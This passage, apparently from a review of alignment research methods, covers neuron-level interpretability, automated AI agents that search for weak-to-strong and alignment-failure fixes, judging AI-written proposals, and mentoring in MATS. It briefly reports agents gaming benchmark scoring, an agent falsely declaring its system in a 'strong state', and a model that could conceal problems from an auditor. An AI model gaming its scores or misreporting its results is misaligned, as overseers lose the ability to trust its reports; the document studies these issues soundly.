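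The 90% figure comes from a preliminary audit, and Cammarata says it depends on how much weak activity is counted and what qualifies as one job. Cammarata's colleagues provide more systematic evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the neurons they examined in a Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A separate model used written descriptions of neurons to judge whether each would respond to a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, though telling apart passages on similar subjects would be a harder test.

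In November 2026, Anthropic published Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which re-examined three reasons for abandoning neurons as the unit of analysis: neurons respond to unrelated inputs, layers represent concepts differently, and facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output as well as what activates it. For example, one neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it contributes "John" to the output.

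In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still interpret them. The 1% figure doesn't directly contradict the low 2023 scores, because those scores measured how well people or models could describe what activates a neuron.

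Critics have found limits to the new results. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 models need to keep their prediction error within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each piece of text rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining what a large model does could therefore take far more work than explaining a small one, even if every neuron is clear. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests that superposition may occur in the channel that carries information between layers, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons.

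Neurons have also had mixed results in the kind of comparison that counted against SAEs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though better than keyword search. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons need no extra training, but these results don't suggest that researchers should abandon the alternatives again.

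It was reasonable to stop working on neurons in 2023, because the available tools explained very few of them and SAEs were a promising alternative. The evidence that superposition made neurons unreadable in general was much weaker. If Cammarata is right, the best-known demonstration was a single misread example, and much of the other evidence came from old or very small networks. Anthropic had already shown with its redesigned model that a network's design could greatly affect how readable its neurons were. Researchers who preferred SAEs would have done well to repeat the old tests on neurons whenever models or tools improved substantially.

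### Failures without a record

All three cases involve well-known groups that chose to explain their decisions. A commenter on the announcement from Nanda's team remarked that most people "pivot quietly". In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues noted that they could find surprisingly few negative results about SAEs on practical tasks, despite the tool's popularity. Other researchers may have had negative results and moved on without publishing them, which would have made SAEs look better than they were.

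Missing records also make it impossible to say how often researchers give up too early. Suppose they drop 100 directions, 10 of which would succeed if somebody tried again. If five of those 10 become known because somebody revives them, and only five of the other 90 leave a written account, half of the known directions will have been dropped too early, compared with 10% of all the dropped directions.

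The written accounts can also be incomplete, because people usually write them after the decision and, like Dunbar's biologists, may have forgotten some of their reasoning. But even an unpolished account can be useful. Smith and colleagues published their SAE results as informal "snippets" because they didn't think the material would make a good paper. Other researchers could still learn from them which tests the team had run, why it had changed its priorities and what might justify another attempt.

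## AI agents that propose and test alignment ideas in bulk

An automated researcher is an AI agent that proposes ideas, runs the experiments and decides what to try next. It can record every failure as it goes. Researchers can also repeat a search by starting the same team of agents seven times and changing one condition, whereas nobody can rerun MIRI's research push with a different stopping rule. Researchers working with Anthropic published two studies of such agents in 2026.

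### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more knowledgeable than they are. Researchers imitate this problem with two language models, in a setup called weak-to-strong supervision. A small, weak model labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. The larger model may copy the mistakes, or it may use what it learned in earlier training to become more accurate than the small model.

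In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* how they had set AI agents to work on this problem. They scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the student's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and C is the accuracy the student would reach by learning from correct answers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct answers. A student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

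The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a total cost of about $18,000. In the example above, a PGR of 0.23 corresponds to an accuracy of 64.6%, and 0.97 to 79.4%.

The comparison favours the agents, because they could invent methods while the human researchers only tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked, so part of the 0.97 may come from fitting that test. Results on other tasks are more informative. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, about twice the human baseline for code. The second-best method scored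 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be correct, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but in production it added only 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. The strong model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. They tried only one simple way of measuring those preferences, so the idea might still work with a better one.

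### Starting points and dropped ideas

Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague direction. One was to try interpretability tools, and another was to give some training examples more weight. A second team of nine, given no directions, soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions, and progressed more slowly. Anthropic reports that this team still reached almost three times the human baseline, which means a PGR of a little under 0.7.

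Agents did worse with more specific guidance. During development, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large list of concrete ideas for the agents to work through. The list leaned heavily toward a few approaches, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Agents following the list used computing time on ideas they would otherwise have dropped after the first bad results. Agents also did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, from proposal to plan to code, than when given no prescribed workflow. Without one, they often began by quickly testing the assumption their idea depended on, much as Steinhardt recommends to people.

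Wen and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing what to try next. An evolutionary search keeps and modifies ideas based only on their scores, so it can abandon a good idea that scored badly because of a fault in the training run, such as unstable settings. An agent that reads the training logs can find the fault, correct it and run the idea again.

How much diagnosis helps depends on the supply of ideas. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are good, each test takes two hours, and 30% of tests fail because of a fault that is visible in the logs. Dropping ideas based on their scores alone finds seven good ones in 200 hours. Rerunning the 30 faulty tests finds all ten in 260 hours, not counting the time spent reading logs. The yield per hour rises by only 10%, so diagnosis adds little when equally promising ideas are plentiful, but much more when good ideas are hard to replace. The lessons about lists,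 workflows and diagnosis all come from development runs, and Wen and colleagues did not confirm them at full scale.

The agents also succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the ability to sense which ideas will work. The bottleneck would then move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. Volume could help here because a computer could score every method against known answers, which is an unusually good way to filter ideas.

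### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach to ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to retrain a small language model. The model was trained with each method for about 30 minutes on one processor, then scored on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

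The score for each benchmark was the percentage of the gap between the starting result and a perfect one that the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is lower when progress is uneven. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 2% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 34% but a geometric mean of 17%. If a method makes no progress on even one benchmark, its overall score is zero.

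Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method. The system then locked the text so that the agent couldn't change its reasoning to fit the result, much as a registered report does for human researchers. The agents produced 1,601 methods.

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced the unwanted behaviour in almost all audits in which another AI model invented situations to provoke it.

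The methods may have harmed the models in other ways. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability. Their check rules out a collapse in ability, but it could miss a fall of about 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method outscored the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour in model usage, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers.

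The comparison was unequal because the researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction, which the agents would have had many chances to make. Chen and colleagues also warn that the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores, so the winner's curse biases it upward. If all methods were equally good, the best of 150 scores would be about 2.6 standard errors too high, compared with 1.0 for the best of four, roughly the number of human ideas per failure. Chen and colleagues propose that people build the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

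The results also suggest that the last ideas in a long search add little. On average, the agents reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. In a week-long search on a much larger model, the winning method appeared 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later attempts beat it.

Small gains at the top of the ranking may not be real improvements. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different parts of the ranking. The audits score behaviour from 1 (safest) to 10.

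| Position on the benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Best | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Prompt injection means following instructions someone has hidden in a document or other data. For both failures, the middle method was about as safe as the winner. Four methods per failure are too few to tell whether gains stop around the middle or continue slowly. But a researcher with a few dozen tested methods may learn more from auditing the better half than from producing another hundred.

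### Why variety helped in only one study

In the April study, agents with distinct starting directions did much better, but Chen and colleagues found no such advantage. Their 30 searches that each began from one of the human ideas reached scores similar to those of 30 searches in which the agents chose their own direction. They also found no link between how broadly agents explored and how well they did.

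A separate experiment on jailbreaks tested variety more directly. Some teams of five agents began with five different human ideas, some shared one and some had none, with seven runs of each kind. Chen and colleagues sorted the resulting methods into eight types and measured their diversity in bits, from 0 if only one type appears to 3 if all eight are equally common. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to 3.7 equally common types, and teams with one idea began at 1.5 bits, equivalent to 2.8. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the search, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 1.3 types. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance.

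The two studies tested different kinds of guidance. In the April study, the directions that helped were vague, and lists of specific ideas made the agents do worse. In the August study, the agents received a complete method and were told to implement it faithfully before trying anything else. Starting from that method did not help them, and the study did not test distinct vague directions.

The agents also stayed varied for longer in April, because their assigned directions kept them from converging. The five human ideas in August made only a brief difference. The jailbreak experiment shows that a varied start is not enough, but not what would have happened if the agents had stayed varied.

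The problems also differed. Existing methods for weak-to-strong supervision worked poorly on the April task, so agents had good reason to search widely. Many of the August failures already had a well-known remedy, and the agents began by reading a shared survey of the literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published approach, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. Agents can reasonably converge when a good approach is known, and on two failures they switched approaches once another worked better.

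The April result is also less certain than its size suggests, because Wen and colleagues ran only one team under each condition. When Chen and colleagues repeated a condition in a different experiment, the results varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure. Their finding about breadth is also weakened because it relies partly on comparing diversity over time with the best score so far, which can never fall, whatever the agents explore.

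Most plausibly, different vague directions help when nobody knows which approach works, and help less when a strong one is already available. Much of alignment resembles the first case. But forcing agents to be original seems risky. In a further test, Chen and colleagues let agents train only methods that a judge model rated as surprising. In the audits, the winning method for power seeking was much safer than the one from the ordinary search, but the winning method for sycophancy was less safe.

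Agents also converge on similar ideas in other kinds of research. For *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) generated 219,655 ideas with five agent systems and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human papers in the same area, and they stayed closer to the papers the agents had started from than later human work did. Thousands of people with different training wrote the human papers, so one person's ideas might look concentrated by the same measure. But replacing a field of researchers with copies of one model would lose that variety.

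An agent may prefer small, safe changes partly because of how people set it up. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) attributes one agent's preference for such changes mainly to its workflow. The paper suggests reserving part of the budget for ambitious ideas but does not test this.

### Judging ideas before running them

Agents can test every idea when each test takes 30 minutes, but many alignment experiments take weeks. For those, someone has to choose which ideas to test based on written proposals, and AI-written proposals can look better than they are.

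Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this with 43 researchers. Each received a randomly chosen idea for a project on language models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They spent 103 hours on average carrying it out and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares the papers' average scores out of 10 with the scores reviewers had given the original proposals.

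| | AI, proposal | AI, finished project | Human, proposal | Human, finished project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas as proposals, but lost that lead when people carried them out. Their effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for the human ideas. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects these differences could be due to chance. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases.

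Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that a method would work and asked how interesting it would be if it did, while reviewers of the finished projects could see poor results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The AI had also proposed some studies that were too ambitious, such as ones that needed native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers. Six projects replaced human judges with automatic ones, but leaving those projects out did not change the conclusions.

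Si and colleagues used ideas from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and all of them concerned ways of prompting language models. Newer models may write better proposals, but it is likely to remain difficult to judge a proposal from its text, because some of the necessary information comes only from running the experiment.

Newer models still have trouble judging research proposals. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Ho, Liu and colleagues collected 1,099 machine-learning proposals to test whether models could recognize unsound ones, and found the models strongly biased toward approval. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time.

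If quality and errors are normally distributed, 60% agreement on pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3. Even if the researchers' preferences were perfectly accurate, the proposal this filter ranked highest out of 100 would on average be about 0.8 standard deviations better than the mean, compared with 2.5 for a perfect filter.

Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, tested whether agents can choose among their own ideas. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, read seven recent papers on language models and proposed small follow-up experiments in sets of five. They ranked each set and predicted the outcomes, and a separate agent tried to run all 415 experiments. The agents' top-ranked experiment was the most valuable of the five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But Kanke found no evidence that the top-ranked experiment was better than the one the agent had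 written down first.

Three AI models rated 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agents tended to write obvious experiments first and rank them highly. At least in this study, running all five small experiments was a better use of the agents than relying on their ranking. Models supplied every label, so the evidence would be stronger if people had checked them.

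### Holding on too long and giving up too soon

Agents that run their own experiments can be overconfident about weak ideas. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five published papers, removed the method each had introduced, and asked agents to find one that beat the earlier methods. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded in one of 15 runs. In another run, an agent declared its system was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the existing method. The agent had not checked whether the basic components worked.

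Agents often blamed poor results on the settings or too little training, and kept adjusting the same approach. They still fell short of existing methods when given a brief description of the published solution, so their main problem seemed to be carrying out ideas. When given twelve more hours, they usually spent the time on repeated attempts. Garikaparthi and colleagues used models that are now about a year old, and agents in the later Anthropic studies carried out ideas much more reliably.

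Not all newer models are overconfident. In Kanke's experiments, four of the six models overestimated how often their results would pass the thresholds they had set, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 underestimated it. The predictions were more accurate than assuming an average success rate. However, a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals predicted the results about as well, so an agent's extra reading gave it no measurable advantage.

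Agents can also give up too early. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, along with six days and $3,000 for model usage. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the programming and experiments without difficulty. Their first hypotheses were reasonable, ambitious and similar to the original authors' own, but they dropped them within ten hours after small tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both spent less than half of their budget for model usage.

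A negative result from a small test is often a poor reason to drop an ambitious idea. Suppose an idea has a 30% chance of being right, and the test would detect a real effect only 40% of the time and give a false positive 5% of the time. A negative result lowers the chance that the idea is right to 21%, which may still be high enough to justify a larger test.

These agents abandoned difficult ideas on weak evidence and then defended the ideas that remained. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added qualifications but did not reconsider their approach. Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all of the same failures when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, so the exact scores are weaker evidence than the decisions recorded in the agents' logs.

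### Problems without an automatic score

Kirgis and colleagues' main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that produced the successful methods in the August study. The agents in that study received a score after every attempt, while those in the open-ended projects had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and whether the evidence was good enough. The results suggest that agents can already take over much of the search when researchers have a good automatic score, but are much less dependable without one.

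Much of alignment has no such score. Wen and colleagues could calculate PGR only because they had the correct answers and hid them from the agents. People who supervise a system that knows more than they do may not have correct answers. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in earlier models to attract attention. Other failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, so agents could test far fewer ideas. There is also no obvious way to automatically score a failure story or a definition of deception.

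A score can also be too narrow. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimize only one benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect result. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). A similar experiment on jailbreaks had the same outcome. Using several benchmarks helped, but they can't reveal a failure that all of them miss. Some agents in both Anthropic studies also gamed the scoring, so people need to inspect the methods and test them on data the agents can't reach.

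Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help train agents for work that is harder to measure, such as planning research projects. Researchers would first have to show that a method which works on problems with known answers also works on problems without them. The weak result in production and the mixed results on code are reasons not to assume that it does.

The closest test so far of an AI system helping to align a more capable one still relied on automatic scoring. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version, trained on only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. However, the agents had optimized for scores on that same audit, and a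 model that concealed a problem from the auditor could have scored just as well.

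## What supervisors can do

When no automatic score exists, somebody has to judge which ideas deserve more work, and newcomers to alignment research usually can't do this well. A supervisor can make these judgements for them or teach them to make their own. Neel Nanda, who has mentored about 50 junior researchers, tries to do both. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, an invitation to join his group in the MATS training programme, he offers to "lend you my research taste and bootstrap your own". He uses "taste" broadly, to include decisions such as when to leave a dead end. He thinks it takes a long time to learn, because feedback is slow, but very little time to use.

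Screening a trainee's ideas can conflict with teaching the trainee to have better ones. Suppose one in five of a trainee's ideas is good, each takes two weeks to test, and the supervisor can recognize three-quarters of the bad ones without rejecting any good ones. In twelve weeks the trainee can test six ideas. Working alone, they would expect to find 1.2 good ones. If the supervisor screens the ideas first, half of those left are good, so the trainee would expect to find three. But a trainee who only hears which ideas to drop will have no better ideas at the end of the programme than at the start, and will have seen fewer failures to learn from.

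Trainees can get more practice by guessing the supervisor's verdict before hearing it. Nanda's *My Research Process* compares a mentor's answers to "supervised data", the labelled examples that teach a model faster than trial and error. Before asking which of two experiments to run, the trainee predicts the mentor's answer and reasons, then asks about any difference. Nanda also suggests that trainees privately rate their ideas out of ten before looking at the mentor's ratings. Comparing ratings for twenty ideas takes perhaps an hour, whereas getting results from six two-week projects takes twelve weeks.

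These comparisons teach trainees the supervisor's opinions, which may be wrong. Even experienced safety researchers often disagree about which of two proposals is better. Trainees also need to see some of their own ideas fail. Nanda finds that people usually become confident in their ideas well before their intuitions are any good, and that seeing a few exciting ideas fail helps those who are too attached to flawed ones. A supervisor should probably let a trainee test a doubtful idea if it takes a day or two, and save firm objections for ideas that would take months.

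### Nanda's stages and sprints

*How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) divides research into choosing a problem, exploration, understanding and distillation. A mentor can choose the problem for a newcomer. During exploration, the researcher tries to gain information and doesn't need a hypothesis yet. Understanding means testing specific hypotheses, and distillation means reducing the findings to a few claims with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic.

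For example, a researcher might begin by asking what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat. Exploration might suggest that the model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. The researcher would then look for evidence for and against this, and write up whatever the evidence supported. Writing often exposes missing experiments, which can send the researcher back to an earlier stage.

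Researchers who are exploring should change approach when they are no longer learning anything, even if no result has gone against them. Once they are testing a hypothesis, they should stop when the evidence settles it or shows that the question made no sense. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they are still exploring but believe they should already have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step. A supervisor who demands a hypothesis in the first week could make this worse.

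He advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway mini-projects of one to five days each. Many of these extend a published paper, because having good ideas is the slowest skill to learn. A researcher can learn within hours whether an experiment's code works, but may need weeks to learn whether changing direction was right and months to learn whether an idea was good. After each mini-project, the newcomer spends at least an hour reviewing what worked and what they would do differently.

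Trainees then move on to sprints of one to two weeks. At the end of each sprint they switch to another project unless the current one seems truly promising. Within a sprint, Nanda suggests that trainees should probably try another approach after five hours without learning anything new, and seriously consider another project after two days. These rough limits are based on his experience, and nobody has tested them against other limits. He thinks pressing trainees to leave a failing direction is one of the most valuable things he does as a mentor.

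### The MATS programme

MATS is a research fellowship, based mainly in Berkeley and London, whose mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic and nonprofits such as ARC. The fellowship moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the main programme is full time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps with strategy and stalled projects. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

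Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and about 80% of applicants in recent cohorts got one. MATS (2026) bases these decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work during the main programme. It also lists a willingness to "revise or abandon initial ideas" among the traits of fellows who do well.

Mentors differ in how much they decide for the fellow. Anthropic's mentors pitch a range of projects, and fellows get about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. At ARC, mentor and fellow choose together, and most fellows work on several projects. In a group that builds cybersecurity tests, the mentors assign the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. Anthropic's arrangement looks like a good compromise between the supervisor's two jobs, because mentors have already screened the ideas but fellows still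 practise comparing them.

Nanda's own group is more selective. Applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice. The best 32 or so join a five-week online phase that ends with a two-week sprint in pairs. About eight of them, chosen largely for their work in that sprint, continue to the 12-week programme. MATS (2025) announced the same numbers for his summer 2026 group.

A sprint is a noisy test of a person. Suppose half the candidates are strong and have a 50% chance of a good sprint, while the others have a 25% chance. Then 67% of those who have a good sprint are strong, but so are 40% of those who have a poor one. Nanda calls his assessment of applicants very noisy and warns that some people find the competition very stressful. In one cohort, he helped eight to ten people who did not go on to the main programme write papers based on their sprints.

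MATS reports on its website that its fellows have produced more than 215 publications over the last four years, with over 17,000 citations, and that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that 203 of 295 fellows (69%) in earlier cohorts had at least one publication. Only 12 of 87 in the newest cohort did, but they had had about six months to publish.

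In 2024 MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

None of this shows how much the programme adds. MATS made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, and people who pass that selection might have published anyway. Alumni who benefited may also have been more likely to answer the survey. The figures are publication counts, so they don't show how many ideas fellows dropped or whether they dropped the right ones.

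### Mentors, setbacks and repeated attempts

More evidence comes from other sciences. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) studied nearly 40,000 scientists who had published about 1.17 million papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compared protégés whose mentors later won prizes with similar protégés of other mentors. The prizewinners' protégés were two to four times as likely to win a prize, enter the US National Academy of Sciences or become highly cited "superstars".

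The most successful protégés worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors. Kellogg Insight, a business school's magazine, attributes their success to the mentor's tacit knowledge (skills that are hard to write down) combined with the protégé's willingness to apply it to something new. That would favour teaching judgement over supplying ideas. But these findings are correlations. Ma and colleagues could match people only on recorded characteristics, and future prizewinners may attract better students. More able protégés may also be more likely to choose their own topics.

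*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) comes closer to establishing cause. It compared junior scientists who had applied for a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), worth $1.3 million on average. Of these, 623 had just missed the funding threshold and 561 had just passed it. The two groups had been statistically indistinguishable on all 11 characteristics it checked, including earlier hit papers.

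Among those who kept applying for or receiving NIH grants, the two groups published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners, even though the near-miss group had received less NIH money. But a near miss raised a scientist's chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by an estimated 12.6 percentage points.

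The people who left may have been weaker, which would make those who stayed look better. To check this, Wang and colleagues removed narrow winners with many papers and few hits until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss group still did better. The evidence for a causal effect is strongest for leaving, because that estimate covers everyone near the threshold, and less secure for later success, which was measured only in those who stayed.

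The higher hit rate among near-miss applicants who stayed would do little more than make up for those who left. If 88 stayed for every 100 narrow winners, they would produce about 0.88 × 1.21, or 1.06, times as many hits in total as the winners. Wang and colleagues warn against deliberately putting obstacles in junior scientists' way. They also found that changes of direction, collaborators or institution didn't explain the gap between the groups, so the results don't support telling trainees to change subject after a setback.

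*Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared people who eventually succeeded after repeated failures with people who never did, using data on 776,721 applications for the same kind of NIH grant, start-up companies, and attacks by terrorist organizations. Both groups had failed about as many times in a row, and their first attempts were about equally good. But those who eventually succeeded made each new attempt sooner after the last, and this difference was already detectable by the second failure. Their second attempts were also better than their first, although for grants this improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09).

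Yin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every attempt has many parts, such as a budget and preliminary data. For each part, a person makes a new version with probability

p = (1 − x)^α

where x is the score of the best version from the last k attempts, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α measures how strongly a good score discourages changes. Otherwise the person reuses the best version. If α is 0.5, a part that scores 0.51 has a 70% chance of replacement, and one that scores 0.99 has a 10% chance.

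In the model, people keep improving only if k is greater than 1/α, which is 2 in this example. Those who look back at only one attempt stagnate and work harder, because they keep losing good parts and remaking them. Those who look back at three improve as fast as those who remember everything.

The evidence is observational, and the tests used the timing and quality of attempts but did not track which parts people reused. Applicants who received encouraging reviews may simply have resubmitted sooner. Still, a supervisor can easily ask what a trainee will keep from a failed project, such as its dataset or code.

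### Practices and their support

Supervisors can agree on a stopping condition with a trainee before a project starts. The evidence for this is reasonable but indirect. Hypotheses succeed much less often in registered reports than in other papers, which suggests that people interpret results more strictly when they have committed themselves beforehand, though other differences contribute to the gap. Nobody seems to have compared trainees who had such conditions with similar trainees who didn't. A useful condition is specific enough that the trainee can apply it without asking. For instance, they could agree to drop a deception probe if, after two weeks, it does no better on a new topic than a simple keyword search. The agreement also constrains the supervisor, who may have suggested the idea and be reluctant to give it up.

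The argument for crediting well-documented negative results is strong, but there is little evidence about what happens when supervisors do this. Trainees who need a paper for their next job have good reason to keep adjusting a failing method, or to drop it without writing anything down. Nanda values a carefully analysed negative result much more than a poorly supported positive one. To earn credit, a trainee should record what they tried, why they think it failed and what would justify another attempt. They should also show that the test could have detected a success, because otherwise the supervisor may reward broken experiments.

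Several critics are probably better than one. The most detailed evidence comes from Dunbar's laboratory meetings. The MATS survey also supports this, with 82% of alumni rating their peers as a significant or the most valuable part of the programme, compared with 72% for mentorship. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than graduate mentors did, so a first supervisor need not be the most important one. All of this evidence is correlational. At least one critic should come from outside the group of people who encourage the trainee, and critics should write down their views before they talk, so that they don't just agree with the most senior person.

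The best evidence concerns why supervisors should judge ideas and people separately. In Wang and colleagues' study, scientists who stayed in research after their proposals narrowly failed went on to do at least as well as those whose proposals narrowly succeeded. A few failed sprints, like a short run of papers without a hit, are weak evidence about a person. A supervisor can learn more from the quality of the trainee's decisions, such as whether they predicted the likely problem, ran an informative test and stopped on time.

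This separation is difficult when the person who hears about a trainee's failures also decides whether the trainee can stay. MATS's double-blind review helps, but the mentor's endorsement still counts. Programmes could ask research managers to discuss failed ideas with trainees and keep those conversations out of the decision. No study has tested whether trainees would then drop bad ideas sooner.

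### Short projects and hard problems

A serious objection to this kind of training is that it teaches people to avoid hard problems. Someone with two weeks to impress a mentor will choose a question likely to produce a result in that time. If that earns them a place, they may conclude that good research means choosing such questions. Nanda's advice could encourage this, since he recommends that beginners choose projects with clear, early feedback over ambitious ones that take a year to show results. He also expects fellows to publish, and says the typical fellow in his group publishes at least one paper at a leading conference.

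Nanda intends the short projects as a stage of training. A sprint that goes well leads to another on the same project, and he warns beginners against switching so often that they never learn how to get unstuck. MATS fellows spend about 60% of their time in the extension, which gives them many more months for a difficult question. But they have to apply for it after 10 to 12 weeks, so a fellow whose hard problem has produced nothing by then may be at a disadvantage.

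The objection therefore seems stronger against using short projects to select people than against using them for practice. There are no published data on whether former trainees choose easier problems than other researchers, and it would be hard to separate the effect of their training from the effect of their later jobs.

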